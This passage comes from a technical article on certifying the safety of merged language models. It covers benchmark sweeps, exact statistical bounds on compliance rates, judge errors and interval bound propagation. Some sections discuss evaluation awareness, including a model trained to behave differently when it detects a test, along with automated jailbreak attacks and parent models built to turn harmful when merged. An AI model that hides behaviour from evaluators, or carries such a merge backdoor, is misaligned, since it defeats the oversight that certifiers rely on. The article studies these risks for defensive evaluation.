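| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
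| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

For Gemma, moving a tenth of the way from the instruction-tuned model to the base model (α = 0.9) lowers the ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2, which erases about two thirds of the gain from instruction tuning. For Qwen, the same step erases the whole gain. If the scores changed linearly between the endpoints, they would be about 82 for Gemma and 81 for Qwen at this point. At this resolution, neither model has a flat region around the safe endpoint, whereas Peng and colleagues found one on the line from Llama 2 to its chat version. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tests differ, but they show that a flat region found for one property can't be assumed for another.

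The sweep has no measurements between α = 0.9 and α = 1, so the score may climb steadily there or jump. A developer who chose α = 0.95 as a cautious compromise would have no nearby measurement to rely on. At the other end of the sweep, four Gemma models with different weights all score exactly 43.2, which is suspicious. This would happen if each model gave the same answer to nearly every item, and in that case the test cannot distinguish between them.

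Neither test counts refusals. WMDP measures what a model knows, and a model can refuse to explain what it knows. A merged model could therefore stop refusing harmful requests without its WMDP score changing, or its score could rise while it kept refusing. The sweep doesn't measure attack success rate, so it can't support a certificate that limits that rate.

Hu and colleagues suggest α = 0.5 as a simple default that works well across their capability tests. But in their safety table, Gemma at α = 0.5 scores 43.3 on ToxiGen, almost the same as the base model. Going past the instruction-tuned model doesn't solve the problem either, since accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 75.4% at α = 1.1 to 10.3% at α = 2.

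### Does the base model set a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that a merge of a base model with its instruction-tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". They call the base model the safety floor and add that merging creates no new risk for the community because the base model is already public. Their argument covers both how merged models behave and whether publishing one adds risk.

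The claim about behaviour is that no model on the path is less safe than the base model. Averaging weights doesn't guarantee this, so the claim needs evidence from the path. In the infusion pump example, both endpoints were correct but a point between them produced an overdose. The sweep doesn't quite support the claim either. All nine Qwen merges score below the base model on ToxiGen, by up to 2.5 points. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges show more hazardous knowledge than either of their parents.

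These differences are small, and the table gives no error margins, so chance may explain some of them. But WMDP scores may also rise because a merge that recovers general knowledge recovers hazardous knowledge too. Hu and colleagues found that merges often score higher than both parents on ordinary subjects as well. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, Gemma scored 42.4% as a base model, 39.8% after instruction tuning and 44.3% at α = 0.4.

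Separate scores can also understate the risk, because misuse usually needs several abilities at once. The Gemma base model follows only 19% of the instructions in a standard test, which makes it a poor assistant even for a malicious user. The instruction-tuned model follows 77%. One of Hu and colleagues' merges at α = 0.9 follows 76%, and their safety table gives a ToxiGen score of 58.2 at the same α. Hu and colleagues did not measure refusals, but if refusals weakened as much as the ToxiGen score did, the merge would follow instructions about as well as the instruction-tuned model while keeping much of the base model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. It could then be more useful for causing harm than the base model, even if it did no worse on any single safety test.

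The argument about publication is stronger if it starts from both parents instead of the base model alone. When A and B are both public, anyone can merge them in minutes, so releasing the merged file gives a determined attacker very little that was not already available, even if the merge is less safe than both parents. The argument doesn't apply if either parent is private. It also covers only what a release adds for attackers, not the risk to users such as a nurse who relies on the product and would otherwise have used the chat model.

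Even if a merge were always at least as safe as its base model, it could still fail certification. If the base model complied with 60% of harmful requests, a merge that complied with 59% would be slightly safer but still far over a 2% limit. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) repeat the claim about the base model in the conference version of the paper, but they also call for "rigorous and comprehensive safety testing" of any merge that a developer intends to use.

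### When one parent is unsafe

An unsafe parent can be a base model or a fine-tune that has lost its safeguards. On a platform with thousands of fine-tunes, a developer is more likely to pick up the second kind by accident. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024), cited by Choudhary and colleagues, showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result. This is a good reason to test every parent, but it can't show that safe parents are enough, because those merges included an unsafe one.

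How much an unsafe parent spoils depends on the pair. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the same Gemma model twice. One version learned to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness, using data from a benchmark called CARES. The other learned to refuse adversarial requests from a dataset called WildJailbreak. They then merged the two with equal shares and four methods:

| Model | Harm level graded correctly | Adversarial requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
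|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The grading model refuses almost nothing, so it is an extremely unsafe parent by the refusal measure. The linear merge still refuses 81.1% of adversarial requests, far above the parents' average of 44.4%, but its grading performance falls below the parents' average. Both behaviours are relevant to safety, so someone who tested only refusals would have wrongly concluded that merging preserved it.

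The collapse in grading accuracy may be partly due to format. Guessing at random among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, but the original Gemma scores 0.3%, so it must usually fail to give a valid grade. A merge that scores 12.7% may also have stopped answering in the required format, and the accuracy figure can't distinguish this from an inability to recognise harm.

Choudhary and colleagues trace the imbalance to the size of the changes. The refusing model's task vector is four to five times as long as the grading model's in every layer, while the two are almost perpendicular, so they don't directly oppose each other. TIES favours larger changes, which fits this account. To test it, they retrained the refusing model on about 9,000 examples, the same number as for the grading model, instead of 262,000. The retrained model refused 77.0% of adversarial requests. The merges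 then gave:

| Merge with the retrained refusing model | Harm level graded correctly | Adversarial requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| SLERP | 10.5% | 58.8% |
| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE-TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% |

Grading did not recover under three of the four methods, which weakens the explanation based on task vector size. A linear merge halves both task vectors whatever their length, and half of the grading update may be too little to produce valid grades. Merging the grading model with the original Gemma at α = 0.5 would test this. The DARE-TIES result is more worrying for a certifier. With the same recipe and grading model, changing the other parent's training data cut the merged model's refusal rate from 85.3% to 29.2%, although that parent's own rate fell only from 88.0% to 77.0%.

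All these merges use equal shares, so the experiment can't show where along a path either behaviour disappears. It also covers only one small model and one pair of parents. Choudhary and colleagues recommend testing a range of shares next.

### When both parents are safe

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) concludes that merging fine-tunes of aligned base models did not significantly weaken the safety inherited from those base models. For each model family, its experiments merged every possible pair from a pool of five fine-tunes for different tasks, which gives ten merges per configuration. When the merged models received plain AdvBench requests, without any attack technique, the average attack success rate stayed near zero across the configurations.

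This result is encouraging for ordinary merges of well-behaved fine-tunes from one family, but averages can hide differences between merges. If ten merges had an average rate of 1%, each might comply with 1% of the requests, or nine might comply with none and one with 10%. AdvBench is also an easy test for aligned models. The four chat models in Peng and colleagues' study complied with at most 2.5% of its requests, so a merge could lose much of its resistance to cleverly worded requests before it began complying with plain ones. The result also covers particular merges and not a fine sweep over α, so it supports claims about those models but not about every model along an interpolation path.

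Peng and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, closer to the hospital's case because one parent is a fine-tune of the other. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones. The result complied with about 0.2% of harmful requests, no more than the chat model. They then mapped safety on the plane through these two models and a third trained only on the harmful examples. The two safe models lie in the same basin, which extends from one to the other, and the third lies outside it. This is an example of a fine-tune that changed the weights and kept the model's safety, but it covers only one pair of safe models, tested with 80 requests at each point.

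The scoring method limits what both results can show, particularly if it relies on refusal phrases, because it would then count a reply that apologizes and goes on to give half the requested instructions as a refusal. *AlignMerge* (2025), which presents a safety-preserving merging method, gives reason to take such partial failures seriously. It compares replies from plain merges of a safety-focused and a utility-focused model, and describes "a small but important set of failure modes" on harmful and dual-use requests. The problem replies often scored below the thresholds of an automatic toxicity classifier, although the paper's other measures placed them further from the safety-focused parent. These are selected examples, so they show that borderline replies occur but not how often.

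*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that each pass safety tests but were deliberately built to become harmful when merged. A merge's safety therefore can't, in general, be inferred from its parents' test results alone, even if many merges of models without such tampering turn out well. A supplier who trained both parents has much less reason to worry about this than one who downloaded them from strangers.

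### Smooth averages and sudden switches

Two studies of merges between instruction-tuned and reasoning models give evidence of how quickly behaviour can change along a path. Lan, Hu and colleagues (*MI-Distillation*, 2026) interpolated between an instruction-tuned model (A) and a reasoning model (B) in two Qwen families, with 14 and 32 billion weights, to produce a range of worked solutions for training smaller models. On 500 mathematics problems, the length of the written reasoning changed smoothly with α. The smaller models usually learned most from solutions written by a merge between the endpoints.

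The smaller Qwen3 pair discussed earlier seemed to behave quite differently, since its replies switched abruptly from never including thinking to always including it. However, the two results involve different quantities as well as different models. Average length can change smoothly even if each reply switches abruptly from short to long, as long as different questions switch at different values of α.

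The same can happen with refusals. Suppose that each harmful request has one value of α at which the model stops refusing it. The attack success rate at any α is then the share of requests whose switching points are at or below that value. If the switching points lie close together, the rate rises sharply, as at the edge of Peng and colleagues' basin. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the rate rises in a straight line, even though each request switches abruptly from refusal to compliance. A smooth curve therefore helps a certificate that limits the average rate, but it offers no assurance about a particular request, such as the one that would harm a patient. Requests can also switch more than once, so a model can give a dangerous reply in the middle of the path but at neither end, as in the pharmacist example.

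## Testing a range of merges: points, prompts and error bounds

A sweep runs the same safety tests on several models along a path. The hospital's supplier could use one to look for a dangerous stretch between α = 0 and α = 0.4, and to support a certificate for that range. How much evidence a sweep that finds no problems provides depends on how many prompts the evaluator sends to each model, how far apart the models are, and how accurately a person or program grades the replies.

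A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the range of α and the highest acceptable compliance rate. The example certificate had a range of 0 to 0.4 and a limit of 2%.
2. Choose the values of α to test.
3. Draw the prompts at random from a described population, and decide how many to use.
4. Build the model at each α with the system prompt, numerical precision and sampling settings that users will get, then run and grade every prompt.
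5. Search around the worst results for something worse.
6. State the claim that the results support, with its assumptions.

The limit has to come first, because a supplier who sets it after seeing the results can always find one that the models meet.

### Prompts for a single model

Suppose a model complies with none of n randomly drawn harmful prompts. A model with compliance rate p would do this with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the 95% upper limit u solves

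(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

Peng and colleagues used 80 prompts at each point of their sweeps. If the prompts were a random sample, a perfect score would give a u of 3.7%, which is too high to support a 2% limit. That limit requires 149 prompts without a compliance.

If the model sometimes complies, the exact upper limit on its compliance rate is the rate at which so few compliances would occur only 5% of the time. One compliance in 80 prompts raises this limit from 3.7% to 5.8%. To keep the limit under 2%, an evaluator needs 236 prompts to tolerate one compliance, or 313 to tolerate two. The evaluator must choose between these plans in advance. Someone who starts with 149 prompts, sees one compliance and then extends the test to 236 gives the model two chances to pass, so a model exactly at the 2% limit would pass 7.5% of the time.

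The usual error bar, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are no compliances. The standard error is then 0, so the upper limit is also 0%, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position*. They recommend the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval, and consider the exact limit too conservative. That advice is good for comparing models but less suitable for certificates. Wilson's one-sided limit for 0 out of 80 is 3.3%, yet a model with a rate just above that would show no compliances in 80 trials 7% of the time. The exact limit keeps the probability of such an error within the stated level.

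The formula also requires independent prompts. If 500 prompts consist of 50 requests in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the effective sample size is 50 and the upper limit is 5.8% instead of 0.6%. Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard correction for such clusters still gave unreliable error bars on small samples. Using one wording per request is simpler.

### Many points at once

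A grid from α = 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 has 21 points. If the evaluator tests each point on separate prompts with a 5% error probability, and all 21 models are just over the limit, at least one will wrongly pass about 66% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the 21 tests. With no compliances in 80 prompts, the upper bound on the compliance rate at each point is then 7.3% instead of 3.7%. An upper bound of 1% at all 21 points requires about 600 prompts per point with no compliances, or about 12,600 replies in total.

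The correction remains valid if every model gets the same prompts, so the evaluator needs only 600 prompts in total. Sharing prompts also makes neighbouring points easier to compare, since any difference comes from the models or from chance in their replies. The number of prompts per point grows slowly as the grid gets finer. A grid of 1,001 points would need 986 prompts at each, and most of the effort would go into running them all on every model.

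### The gaps between the points

To extend the result to untested values of α, the supplier needs a limit on how fast the compliance rate can change with α. Suppose the rate changes by at most 0.4 per unit of α. If the tested points are 0.05 apart, every model between them is within 0.025 of a tested one, so its rate can exceed that model's by at most 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01, or one percentage point. If the tested models all have rates below 1%, every model between them has a rate below 2%.

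For the supplier's range of 0 to 0.4 and its 2% limit, the choice of spacing works out as follows, with the 5% error probability divided equally among the points:

| Spacing | Points | Added for the gaps | Limit at each point | Prompts per point | Total replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.0% | 0% | Impossible | – |
| 0.08 | 6 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1,195 | 7,170 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 517 | 4,653 |
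| 0.025 | 17 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 386 | 6,562 |

Wide spacing leaves so little of the 2% for the tested models that each needs a very long test, while narrow spacing requires testing more models. In this example, total testing is close to its minimum at a spacing of 0.05.

All of this depends on justifying 0.4 as a limit on the rate of change. Without that limit, the models from α = 0.305 to 0.345 could comply with every request, and a sweep in steps of 0.05 would miss them. Using more prompts would make the result at each tested point more precise, but it wouldn't test the models between those points.

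A figure like 0.4 is hard to defend. It means that, over any 0.05 stretch of α, no more than a net 2% of requests switch from refusal to compliance. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity. If so, many requests could switch at nearly the same α.

The measured curves also suggest that many test points would be needed. At the edge of a safety basin, the compliance rate might rise from 0 to 100% between two points 0.05 apart, a change of at least 20 per unit. Keeping the amount added for gaps between test points at 1% would then take 1,001 test points on the full path and nearly a million replies. Even the Gemma sweep by Hu and colleagues, in which the ToxiGen score changed by 28 points over the last tenth of the path, would require about 140 test points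 if compliance changed equally fast.

A sweep can't establish the missing limit on the slope, because the differences between tested points give only a minimum for how steep the curve gets. The curve could have a narrow peak between two points without changing either result. A mathematically derived limit would suffice, but for deep networks such limits are usually far too loose. A supplier who can't justify a limit can make only a list claim, which covers just the tested models.

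### Random values of α

Choosing α at random makes the rate of change irrelevant, at the price of a weaker claim. If at least 5% of the range were unsafe, 59 independent random values of α would all miss the unsafe part with a probability of at most

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

Finding no unsafe model at 59 values supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that less than 5% of the range is unsafe, however jagged the curve is. That still allows an unsafe stretch 0.02 wide in a range from 0 to 0.4, and a user looking for the least cautious setting may find it. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 values, according to a table in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017).

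The method is well established in nuclear safety, where engineers run a computer model of a reactor 59 times with randomly varied conditions. Pál and Makai (2013) warn in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* that it does not rule out rare violations. They propose testing it on a system in which 1% of the possible states break the limit. There, 59 random runs would find no violations 55% of the time.

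They also object that the worst result is not repeatable. If an analyst repeats the 59 runs, the new maximum exceeds the old one half the time. A certifier should therefore not present the highest compliance rate among 59 random settings as the highest on the path.

The "5% of the range" refers to values of α, not to use. If most users leave the slider at 0.3 and the unsafe stretch includes that value, the claim can be true even though most users have an unsafe model. A supplier with records of the settings people choose could sample α from those records. The claim would then be about the share of use.

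The figure of 59 also assumes that the evaluator judges every model correctly, but a finite test can pass an unsafe model. If each unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing, the evaluator needs 62 random values instead of 59. Each value needs newly drawn prompts, because a single shared batch could happen to miss the failures of every unsafe model. For a 2% limit, the evaluator needs 62 × 149 = 9,238 replies.

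### Learn then Test

Often the supplier only needs to know which settings it may offer, so that it can pick the one that is best at medicine. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for this. For each setting on a finite list, the evaluator assumes that the risk is over the limit and certifies the setting only if the data give strong enough evidence against that assumption. A p-value measures the strength of this evidence. Here it is the probability of seeing this few compliances or fewer from a model whose risk is exactly at the limit.

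Suppose the list has five values of α, the limit is 2% and each model gets the same 500 prompts:

| α | Compliances | p-value | Error probability divided (p at most 0.01) | Tested in order from 0.1 (p at most 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0005 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.00004 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.028 | Fail | Pass |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.0098 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.46 | Fail | Fail |

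Dividing the 5% among the five tests certifies three settings. The last column uses fixed-sequence testing, in which the evaluator chooses an order in advance, tests each setting at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The 5% doesn't need to be divided because a false certificate can arise only if the first setting in the order that is truly over the limit passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that an early failure prevents all later settings from being certified. With five compliances at α = 0.1, the p-value there would be 0.065 and fixed-sequence testing would certify nothing, while dividing the 5% would still certify 0.2 and 0.4.

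The hospital's supplier has a natural order for testing, from the cautious chat model upwards. In the earlier sweep of nine points with a 1% limit at each, testing in order reduces the number of prompts needed per point from 517 to 299. The same reasoning applies to any all-or-nothing claim. If the supplier will issue a certificate only when every model on the list passes, it can test each at the full 5% error probability. It has to divide that 5% between the models if it wants to keep those that pass and drop the rest.

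After the test, the supplier may choose any of the certified settings, even using the same data to decide, because the guarantee covers all of them at once. If no setting passes, the supplier gets no certificate. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) applied the method to language models with p-values of this kind, and its procedure also returns nothing when no configuration is good enough.

Learn then Test suits merges well because it doesn't assume that risk rises steadily with α. It requires the prompts to be independent draws from the population the claim is about, and the list of settings and any order to be fixed before the evaluator sees the results. As with any claim about a list of settings, the guarantee doesn't cover the settings in between.

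### Searching for the worst setting

An evaluator searching for unsafe merges wants to use earlier results to choose what to test next. If α = 0.3 looks bad, the next prompts should go to 0.3 and its neighbours, and settings that look fine can wait. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because their guarantee fails if the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes a method that does, the adaptive version of Learn then Test that Zecchin and colleagues introduced in 2024.

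It treats testing as a series of bets that the model is below the limit r. Each setting starts with a stake of 1, and after each reply the evaluator multiplies the stake by

1 + μ (r − L)

L is 1 if the model complied and 0 if it refused, and μ is the size of the bet. With r = 0.02 and μ = 1, each refusal multiplies the stake by 1.02 and each compliance multiplies it by 0.02. If the model is over the limit, these bets lose money on average, so the stake has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. An evaluator can therefore check the stake after every reply and certify the setting as soon as it reaches 20. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) compares this to showing that a roulette wheel is unfair by winning money from it.

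With no compliances, the stake reaches 20 after 152 refusals, three more than the 149 prompts of the fixed plan. With one compliance, it takes 349 refusals in total, compared with 236 prompts for a fixed plan that allows one compliance. Smaller bets lose less when the model complies, but they make the stake grow more slowly when it refuses. If the supplier wants to keep whichever of 21 settings pass, each setting's stake has to reach 420.

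Farzaneh and Simeone mainly want to find good settings efficiently, so their examples use most of the tests on promising candidates. For a safety sweep, it makes more sense to concentrate on the points with the highest rates and the gaps between neighbours whose rates differ a lot. The evaluator should confirm a high rate found this way on fresh data, as with the peak of a loss barrier. If the confirmed rate is clearly over the limit, the claim about the range is false and the supplier can stop testing.

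A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The evaluator could list 1,001 values of α in advance and test only the suspicious ones, but the guarantee would cover only the settings tested and certified. For the rest of the path, an unsuccessful search is informal evidence, and its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

### Picking α from the test results

The supplier may also want to use the sweep to choose a model, shipping the one with the lowest measured compliance rate. Farzaneh and Simeone warn that minimising a measured risk favours settings that look good by chance. Suppose each of the 21 models in a sweep has a true compliance rate of 5% and is tested on its own 80 prompts. In about 30% of such sweeps, at least one model complies with none of its prompts. If the supplier picks that model and reports the single-model upper limit of 3.7%, the reported limit is below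 the true rate. The procedure's error probability is therefore about 30% instead of 5%.

The supplier can fix this by applying the correction for all 21 tests, or by choosing α on one set of prompts and testing that model on another. The second way usually takes less testing. If the chosen model complies with none of 149 new prompts, the ordinary 2% claim holds, however the supplier chose it. But if the model fails and the supplier tests its second choice on the same 149 prompts, the problem returns.

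### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far count compliances as if someone always recognised them. With thousands of replies, an evaluator will usually rely on an automatic judge, often another language model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how its errors distort a measured rate:

measured rate = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) θ + (1 − q₀)

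θ is the true compliance rate, q₁ is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and q₀ is the share of harmless replies that it lets through.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with human experts on 270 replies and reported 9.6% false negatives and 3.7% false positives, both as shares of all 270. The judge's reported precision implies that about 195 replies were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of those and wrongly flagged about 13% of the roughly 75 harmless ones. With q₁ and q₀ both at 0.87, a model that never complies would have a measured rate of 13%, and a model at the 2% limit would have 14.5%.

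Lee and colleagues solve the equation for θ to correct the measured rate, and their error bars include the uncertainty about the judge. In this example, estimating q₀ from 75 harmless replies leaves the corrected rate uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing that to one point would take about 8,000 harmless replies with human labels.

For a limit as low as 2%, it is easier to have a person read every reply that the judge flags, which would be about 65 replies in a test of 500 prompts. This removes false alarms, so only missed violations remain. If the judge misses exactly 13% of violations, a clean test for a 2% limit needs 171 prompts instead of 149. Some studies use two judges and count a compliance only if both flag it. This reduces false alarms but misses more violations, which is the worse error for a certificate. For certification, an evaluator should send a reply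 to a person if either judge flags it.

The judge's accuracy may also change along the path. A judge that the supplier has checked on the chat model's replies may misclassify replies written in the clinical style of models nearer B. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested several judges against 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance when the attack, the model or the topic changed. The sample was unusually hard, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, and they considered just 22% of those harmful. The result therefore exaggerates how often judges fail on ordinary replies, but it is still a concern for a sweep that accuracy depends on the model being judged.

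Ma and colleagues had a similar problem. They merged two kinds of skill into three chat models, using four methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1, and tested each of the 120 merges on the same 400 harmful prompts. In two of the three model families, adding a mathematics skill seemed to make the model safer. The rate of harmful responses fell from 20% to as low as 9% in one family and from 17% to 7% in the other. Most of this apparent improvement came from how the responses were scored, mainly those to requests for copyrighted text.

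An evaluator should therefore check the judge at several values of α, including on replies it did not flag. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one system to another, and proposes a human audit of a random sample in which every reply has a known chance of selection. Its protocol has not yet been run on real evaluations with live judges, but random auditing is a standard method and doesn't depend on the rest of the proposal.

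### Prompts from the test and prompts from users

An upper limit on the failure rate, estimated from random prompts, applies to the population the prompts were drawn from. If a model passes all 500 prompts, the limit for the whole population is 0.6%, but if only five of those prompts are in Thai, the limit for Thai requests is 45%. A claim about a particular language or topic needs a sample drawn from that language or topic.

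The mix of requests in deployment will also differ from the mix in the test. If no kind of request is more than three times as common in deployment as in the test, the compliance rate in deployment can be at most three times the tested rate. A tested rate of 0.6% would then mean at most 1.8% in deployment. This bound does not cover kinds of request that the test left out.

Users can also retry a prompt. If a model draws its replies at random and has an independent 0.5% chance of complying on each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in ten attempts is 4.9%. A supplier that expects persistent users should count a prompt as a failure if any of ten replies complies.

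Attackers also adapt their wording to the model. Ma and colleagues took 50 of their requests and used an automated attack to search for wordings that worked against each model. With fixed prompts, the original Qwen and Llama models had looked about equally safe. Under attack, the rate for the merges of Qwen with the mathematics skill rose from 10–24% to 28–38%, while the corresponding Llama merges stayed at 12% or below. A small set of ready-made attack templates succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests with the Qwen merges and 22% to 24% with the Llama merges.

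The original Qwen model was also vulnerable, and its rate rose from 24% to 48%, so the merges seem to have inherited the weakness. Evaluators should attack the parents as hard as they attack the merge before attributing a weakness to merging. They should also attack the merge directly, since attacks tuned to its parents may miss weaknesses specific to it.

The exact limits still work for such tests if the property being tested specifies the attack. The evaluator draws requests at random, runs a fixed attack with a fixed budget on each, and counts the successes. No successes on 50 requests would give an upper limit of 5.8% on that attack's success rate. A stronger attack could succeed much more often, so the certificate has to name the attack and its budget.

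### Models that recognise a test

Even well-chosen prompts can give misleading results if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and the classifiers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six. At the best layer, the classifier ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that this information affects their behavior.

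The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the evaluator measured.

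In a sweep, a merge may inherit this ability from one parent and refuse test prompts more reliably than the same requests from users. Adding prompts would not correct this, because the exact limit would still describe behaviour under test. An evaluator can check for the problem by writing each request in two forms, one resembling a benchmark item and the other a message from the hospital's own records, and comparing the compliance rates at several values of α. A clear difference would rule out using the benchmark form for the certificate, but equal rates could also mean that the model recognised both forms as tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

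## Proving a property for every model on a path

A sweep leaves gaps between the tested values of α. Using more prompts doesn't close these gaps, but a mathematical proof can. The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which runs a network on ranges of numbers instead of single numbers and returns limits on the outputs that hold for every model in the range. It works on small networks, but on a full language model the limits would be far too wide to use. For a full language model, it is also hard to write down the property to prove.

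### A box around the path

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, applied the method to images. They wanted to prove that no small change to an image could alter a network's answer, so they used ranges of pixel values. For a merge, the input stays fixed and the weights vary:

1. For each weight, take the interval between its values in A and B. These intervals form a box that contains the whole path, because every merged weight lies between the parents' values.
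2. Multiply one input by the first layer's intervals and add up the results, which gives an interval for each unit. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends.
3. Apply the activation function to both ends of each interval. This is valid for functions that never decrease, such as relu.
4. Repeat for the remaining layers.
5. Compare the lowest possible score of the safe reply with the highest possible score of each unsafe one.

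If the safe reply still scores highest in the worst case the limits allow, every model in the box gives it. Otherwise, either some model in the box fails or the limits are too wide to prove the property.

The infusion pump computes w₂ · relu(w₁ · x), with weights (2, 0.5) in A and (0.5, 2) in B, so each weight ranges over [0.5, 2]. At x = 1, these intervals put the hidden unit between 0.5 and 2, where relu changes nothing, and the output between 0.25 and 4. The true maximum on the path is 1.5625. The bound of 4 comes from the model (2, 2), which is in the box formed by the intervals but not on the path.

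A certifier can lower the limit by cutting the path into pieces and giving each piece its own box. The highest of the pieces' limits then holds for the whole path. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example of the same step on an input interval, where the limit is 0 on one half and 1 on the other, so 1 holds for the whole interval. With four pieces, the pump's highest limit is on the piece between α = 0.25 and α = 0.5, where w₁ is at most 1.625 and w₂ is at most 1.25, which gives 2.03. With sixteen pieces, the highest limit falls to 1.68. For any even number n of pieces, the limit exceeds the true maximum by 1.875/n.

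The pump exceeds 1.2 times the prescribed dose somewhere on the path, so dividing the path into more pieces cannot prove that it stays within that limit throughout. One box is enough to prove the limit from α = 0 to 0.05, where the output is at most 2 × 0.575 = 1.15. The output is proportional to x, so this covers every dose.

Cutting a path into shorter segments is practical because a path has only one dimension. A box of weights for a seven-billion-weight model has seven billion dimensions, so halving every side would produce 2 to the power of seven billion smaller boxes.

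According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, bounding one box takes at most four times the computation of an ordinary run. They save time by storing each interval as a centre c and a radius r. The product of a weight w and an activation z then has the upper limit

c_w c_z + |c_w| r_z + r_w |c_z| + r_w r_z

and the lower limit has minus signs before the last three terms. For the pump this gives the same upper limit of 4, but a lower limit of −0.875 instead of 0.25, so the faster formula loses some precision.

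Gowal and colleagues also bound the difference between two scores directly instead of bounding each score separately, which adds almost no computation. Suppose the safe score is 3h and the unsafe score is 2h, with h between 1 and 2. Separate bounds guarantee only that the difference is at least 3 − 4 = −1, but the difference is h, which is at least 1.

### Keeping α in the calculation

The box is loose because it treats the weights as independent, whereas on the path w₂ rises exactly as w₁ falls. A zonotope keeps this link by writing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables. With e = 2α − 1, which runs from −1 to 1,

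w₁ = 1.25 − 0.75e and w₂ = 1.25 + 0.75e

and their product is 1.5625 − 0.5625e², because the terms in e cancel. A zonotope can't store e², so a program has to replace it with a new variable. If the new variable may be anything from −1 to 1, the limit is 2.125. If the program uses the fact that e² is never negative, the limit is exactly 1.5625.

Linear relaxation encloses each quantity between two straight lines instead. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, justifies using it by noting that simple intervals become too loose in deep networks. For the pump, standard formulas for products give two upper bounds on the output, 1 + 2.25α and 3.25 − 2.25α. Both hold, so the output can't exceed 2.125, the value where they cross.

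| Pieces of the path | Limit from separate intervals | Limit from lines in α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.125 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5625 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 1.5625 |
| 16 | 1.68 | 1.5625 |

The lines are exact from two pieces on partly because the peak happens to fall on a cut. With three pieces, the lines give 1.625 and the intervals give 2.25.

*Fast and Complete* (2020) notes that a relu unit needs no approximation if it is always active or always inactive, so it needs linear bounds only if its input can be both positive and negative on the piece. In the silent alarm example, the inputs to both units change sign. At x = 1 they are 1 − 2α and 2α − 1. Interval bounds limit each output to 1 and therefore the total to 2. For s between −1 and 1, relu(s) is never above the line (s + 1)/2, so the outputs are at most 1 − α and α, which add up to 1, the true maximum.

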